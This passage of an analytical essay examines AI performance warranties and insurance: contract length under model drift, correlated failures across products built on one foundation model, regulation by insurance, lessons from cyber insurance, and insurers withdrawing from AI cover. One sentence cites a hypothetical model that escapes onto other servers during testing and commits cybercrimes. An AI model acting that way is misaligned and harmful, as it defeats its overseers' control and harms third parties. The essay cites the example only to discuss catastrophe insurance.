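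Choosing the most accurate cutoff raises the average loss in the worst cases by 77% in screening and by 297% in a second scenario, where 15% of the women have cancer. These figures come from simulations with assumptions such as 2% of missed cancers leading to a paid claim. For a warranty, the example mainly shows that the choice of metric matters, because screening software could meet a 95% accuracy threshold without finding a single cancer.

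Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also calculate how long a contract should last when a model drifts. Renewal costs money because someone must reassess and retrain the model, but waiting lets the risk build up. If renewal costs C and the yearly cost of the extra risk grows by a fixed amount s each year, the best contract length is √(2C/s) years. With a renewal cost of $15,000 and a risk cost that grows by $30,000 a year, the best length is one year. If the risk cost grew four times as fast, it would be six months.

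For the screening software, the best contract length is about 25 months under slow drift and 11.5 months under fast drift. Armilla's one-year term is therefore cautious unless a model drifts quickly. Adjusting the cutoff during the contract can slow the growth in risk, but only retraining brings the risk back to its starting level. The analysis assumes that performance declines smoothly, so it is of little use for a sudden change such as a pandemic.

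### When many contracts fail together

Insurance works best when losses are independent, but contracts on the same AI model are all exposed to its flaws. As Munich Re's *aiSure* explains, an AI system keeps making the same mistakes until someone finds and corrects them.

Suppose eight customers each pay $500,000 a year for the same model, and each contract has a 2% chance of a full refund. The formula from Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, borrowed here for refunds, gives these approximate totals for the eight contracts:

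| How the contracts fail | Expected payout | Average payout in the worst 5% of cases | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $80,000 | $608,000 | $124,000 |
| All together, no cap | $80,000 | $1,600,000 | $183,000 |
| All together, $3 million cap | $60,000 | $1,200,000 | $137,000 |

If the contracts fail together, the required premium is almost 50% higher, even though the expected payout is unchanged. Armilla's cap of $3 million per model removes most of this difference because customers bear the last $1 million of losses. If they shared that shortfall equally, each would receive $375,000 instead of $500,000.

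The cap may also explain how Armilla can offer the volume pricing that One80 Intermediaries mentions for customers who buy several assessments or warranties. Six full refunds of $500,000 reach the $3 million cap. Any further contract on the same model brings in premium without raising the maximum loss, so Armilla can charge less for it. The discount partly reflects weaker cover, because each new customer reduces what the others would receive if the model failed for all of them.

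A cap per model protects an insurer less when many products depend on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build on. For example, an insurer might have 100 contracts of $500,000 each, spread over 50 products built on the same foundation model. At a 4% rate, annual premiums would total $2 million. If an update to the foundation model pushed every product below its threshold, refunds could reach $50 million, or 25 years of premiums. With two contracts per product, refunds for each product would be at most $1 million, well below its $3 million cap. The insurer would need a separate limit for all products built on the same foundation model, and would have to know which products those were.

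*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It describes dependence on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers, because one failure could produce claims at many insurers at once. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but cannot readily price an AI provider's error that affects many clients. Reinsurance offers limited protection because several insurers may rely on the same reinsurer.

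### The missing claims record

Claims data would show whether these prices are right. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that Munich Re already has claims experience with its cover, but he gave no figures. Neither Armilla nor Munich Re appears to have published the number of claims on its AI guarantees or a loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether Ramakrishnan's confidence in Armilla's data is justified.

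Even if an insurer had no claims at first, it would learn little about the failure rate. If each contract has a 3% chance of failing each year, an insurer with 100 independent contracts has about a 5% chance of a year without claims. If the 100 contracts cover only ten models, and all the contracts on a model fail together, the chance is about 74%.

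## Whether insurers can act as private regulators of AI

An insurer that pays when an AI model fails has a financial interest in the model's quality. It can test models before covering them, charge more for risky ones, insist on precautions, monitor models in use and refuse to cover the worst ones. Government regulators do similar things with rules and inspectors, so legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. If it works for AI, a guarantee like Armilla's could improve products as well as compensate buyers.

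The best-known argument that insurers can act as private regulators is *Outsourcing Regulation*, a 2012 article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) quotes their comparison of an insurer to a regulator "setting standards of conduct and monitoring behavior" and summarises why they expect insurers to make the effort. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money from every claim it prevents. Lower risks also allow lower premiums, which attract customers, and clients who agree to precautions tend to be the ones worth insuring. Fire insurance provides a historical example. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts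 model safety codes that American states and cities adopt.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz give the main reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout reports, they accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but argue that competition discourages them from doing so. Suppose Armilla spent $30,000 teaching a vendor to detect drift, and this cut expected claims by $10,000 a year. Armilla would need three years to recover the money, but its warranties last one year. At renewal, a rival that had spent nothing could undercut Armilla, or the vendor might decide it no longer needed cover.

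An insurer can also reduce its payouts without reducing harm. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's 2015 study of insurance against employees' lawsuits, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did less to promote a healthy workplace.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because it also covers fast-changing software and began with little claims data. The evidence on whether it improved clients' security is mixed. A 2021 study by Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that big data and AI had a "largely symbolic" effect on insurers' behaviour. Some insurers have probably made security worse. Because written findings could become evidence of negligence, the lawyers they supply after a breach stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, who then doesn't learn what went wrong.

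Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) gives more hopeful evidence from cyber insurance. Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but they now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses. They have also agreed on some controls that clients must have, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

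These findings describe what insurers do but don't show whether insured firms suffer fewer breaches than similar uninsured ones. A study of American car insurance that Trout cites comes closer to the evidence needed. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer to begin with, and they became 30% safer still under monitoring. A study of cyber insurance, or of Armilla, would also have to separate initial differences from the insurer's effect, because warranted models might be better than others simply because Armilla picked good ones.

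CSIS credits underwriters' requirements with determining what corporate security looked like in practice, but it also says the cyber insurance market matured without a way to verify what clients did. These claims are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if clients changed their practices to suit insurers' questionnaires and nobody checked how well. In that case, the effect on security is unknown.

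Cyber insurance is still profitable because insurers can price it by a client's size, industry and scale of operations, which are easy to check. A firm then pays more as it grows but gets no discount for being careful. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect AI liability insurance to be equally poor at rewarding safety. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage AI companies from deploying too much too fast. This may be true of a large developer, but it would do little for a hospital that wants a more accurate billing model.

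### Where insurers have the most to add

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in the same business as Armilla, and his recommendations would enlarge the market for AI insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it.

Trout's framework starts with how careful a firm would be without insurance. If the firm already takes the right amount of care, an insurer cannot improve on that, and cover only adds moral hazard. Insurers can help where something has distorted the firm's incentives. For example, a company with $10 million in assets has too little reason to prevent a $1 billion accident, because it can lose only the $10 million. A race for market share or overconfident founders can also lead a firm to take too little care. Trout then asks whether insurers would make enough effort to outweigh the moral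 hazard. He thinks they are most likely to do so when they write a few large policies, and when they are specialists or mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders).

By these criteria, insurers can help most in preventing catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes onto other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The victims never bought the model, so they cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Customers can do this, and Trout concludes that insurers have only "limited scope" to make firms more careful about accidents that harm customers.

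The studies of pollution insurance that he cites fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made firms less careful, while cover for rare disasters, such as oil spills, seems to have made them more careful. Insurers have also priced at least one kind of rare disaster fairly well. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report put the figure at once every 20,000.

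Trout does not expect the market to produce such cover for AI by itself, because insurers would rather exclude catastrophes. He proposes that governments require a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, and bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Ideally, he argues, the developers would form a mutual. Dattani (2026) also argues for a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, but the two views are not independent, since Trout thanks Dattani for comments. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications.

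An AIUC report, described in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, estimates that a catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, of which $2 billion would cover only a small fraction. But Trout's main aim is prevention, and an insurer with $2 billion at risk would have good reason to send inspectors.

He also favours strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence, because insurers would then gain less from legal manoeuvres. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that the standard theory biases the analysis towards strict liability.

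Armilla's warranty covers small, fairly frequent failures that mainly hurt the customer, the kind for which Trout expects insurers to add the least value as regulators. In a footnote, he cites work by Logue and Jon Hanson suggesting that consumer insurance such as extended warranties probably makes products less safe overall. This may not apply to a hospital. Hanson and Logue attribute the effect to consumers being numerous, varied and bad at collecting the information an insurer needs, but a hospital is a single customer, and its billing department can collect that information.

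Trout still accepts that warranties can signal quality, which is their older role, and he thinks insurers can make that signal more credible. An Armilla warranty could therefore improve AI products by helping hospitals choose between vendors, even if insurers never told vendors what to do.

### Armilla's warranty, step by step

The initial assessment is probably the strongest part of Armilla's case. Even sceptics of regulation by insurance, such as Abraham and Schwarcz, accept that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses, and Armilla does little except assess and insure AI. The effect of its assessments depends partly on how many models it rejects. A vendor whose model fails the assessment can still sell it without a warranty or try another insurer. If large customers required a warranty, as many already require liability insurance, that would provide some of the compulsion that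 Trout wants from governments.

Premium prices influence vendors much less. With premiums of 3% to 5%, the most a vendor could save on a $400,000 subscription by moving from the worst acceptable risk to the best is $8,000 a year. With eight such customers it would save $64,000, which wouldn't pay for one good engineer. Losing one dissatisfied hospital would cost the vendor $400,000 a year, so poor accuracy already costs vendors far more in lost business than in higher premiums, much as Trout's theory predicts.

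The contract's conditions may even work against quality. Because of the 2024 exclusion for modified models, retraining a drifting model could put a vendor's cover at greater risk than leaving it alone. A vendor that already meets a 95% threshold also gains nothing from the warranty by reaching 98%. And Armilla, like the insurers that hire lawyers after a breach, can reduce payouts without preventing any errors, for example by agreeing to a lower threshold or defining the intended use more narrowly.

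Monitoring is expensive for a policy this small. A cyber insurer can scan a client's network from outside, but to find a billing model's errors someone has to know the right codes. At $3 a chart, checking 1,000 charts a month would cost $36,000 a year, while the premium is at most $20,000. If 60% of the premium goes to claims, at most $8,000 is left for monitoring and everything else. A cyber policy with a $100 million limit might bring in $500,000 a year at the top of Trout's usual price range. Insurance insiders told him that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million, which is far above Armilla's $1 million cap. In practice the hospital does the monitoring, since it has to discover the shortfall before it can claim.

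It is also unclear how much of the loss the vendor bears. If an insurer reimburses the whole refund, the vendor loses only its reputation and perhaps a low renewal premium. Leaving the vendor with 20% of a $400,000 refund would put $80,000 of its own money at risk. Abraham and Schwarcz would call that retained share an absence of insurance, not a way for insurers to regulate. Trout thinks even small deductibles can change behaviour considerably. Still, insurance can hardly make a vendor more careless if the vendor would otherwise have promised no refund.

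The low cap leaves the hospital with a reason to check its bills, but it also creates almost no pressure to prevent large harms. At exactly the promised 95% accuracy, eight hospitals with 50,000 charts a year each would have a total of 20,000 wrong charts a year. If each mistake overcharged a patient by $500, patients would lose $10 million and the warranty would pay nothing.

### The assessor's conflict of interest

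Armilla charges for an assessment and can then sell cover if the result is good. A bad result may end the sale, so an assessor in this position has an incentive to be lenient, particularly with a vendor that might bring many customers.

The usual reply, which Trout makes about insurers in general, is that an insurer is a more believable judge than most because it loses money if it vouches for a bad product. This applies less directly to Armilla, because most of the money at stake belongs to its backers. But they can stop supplying capital if the claims are bad, and Armilla could not sell the warranty without them.

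Armilla's backers would take a long time to notice if its assessments were too lenient. If Armilla covered ten models and its leniency raised each one's yearly chance of failure from 3% to 6%, the chance of a year without failures would fall only from 74% to 54%. The backers would therefore do better to repeat some of the assessments themselves than to wait for failures. They could also tie Armilla's commission to later claims, as is common in insurance.

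CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. This would separate testing from selling cover, but an independent tester would not bear the insured losses when a model fails. If the vendor chose and paid the tester, the tester would also have a reason to be lenient. I expect a tester hired by the insurers backing the guarantee would work best, though a $12,000 premium may not cover the cost.

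### Whether insurers are withdrawing

The argument so far assumes that insurers want to cover AI, but in September 2026 CSIS argued that most of them are instead "regulating by withdrawal". CSIS cites reporting by The Information that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. CSIS expects many businesses to treat AI they cannot insure as if it were illegal.

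Brokers also dislike the broadest AI exclusions. In Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, John Doyle of the broker Marsh warns of "real confusion and uncertainty" and calls for a more nuanced approach.

An insurer with approval for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson published less than two weeks after the CSIS paper, gives a different picture. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND found some insurers that exclude AI losses and some that cover them, but that the largest group has said nothing either way. RAND inferred the size of this group by elimination and had no data on how many insurers have adopted the new standard exclusions.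 The two reports are compatible if most of the withdrawal CSIS describes has yet to happen.

Policies that don't mention AI are no better as regulation, because an insurer that hasn't decided whether it covers AI is unlikely to test a client's models or reward careful use. The client may also have to go to court to find out whether it is covered.

RAND's figures also complicate CSIS's explanation for the retreat, which relies on a steep rise in lawsuits over generative AI. Of the 249 such suits in one database, 150 concern intellectual property or how developers trained their models. These suits are a serious problem for developers, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But the suits provide little evidence of how often a billing model gets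 a code wrong.

*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) gives the most optimistic view of supply. Abraham and Sharkey count silent policies as existing cover and expect explicit AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance started similarly small and grew to $16.6 billion a year in the United States, but it took about 20 years to mature, so growth in AI insurance may also be slow. Demand is uncertain too. In a survey cited by CSIS, more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers wanted cover for AI risks, but Neil Kessler, who runs the broker CRC Specialty, foresees harder conversations about budgets (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

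Abraham also co-wrote the main critique of regulation by insurance. The two positions are consistent, because cover can become plentiful without making anyone more careful. Trout himself notes that when insurers compete hard for market share, the pressure to cut prices may weaken their efforts to prevent losses. The assessment would be an obvious expense for a new rival to Armilla to cut.
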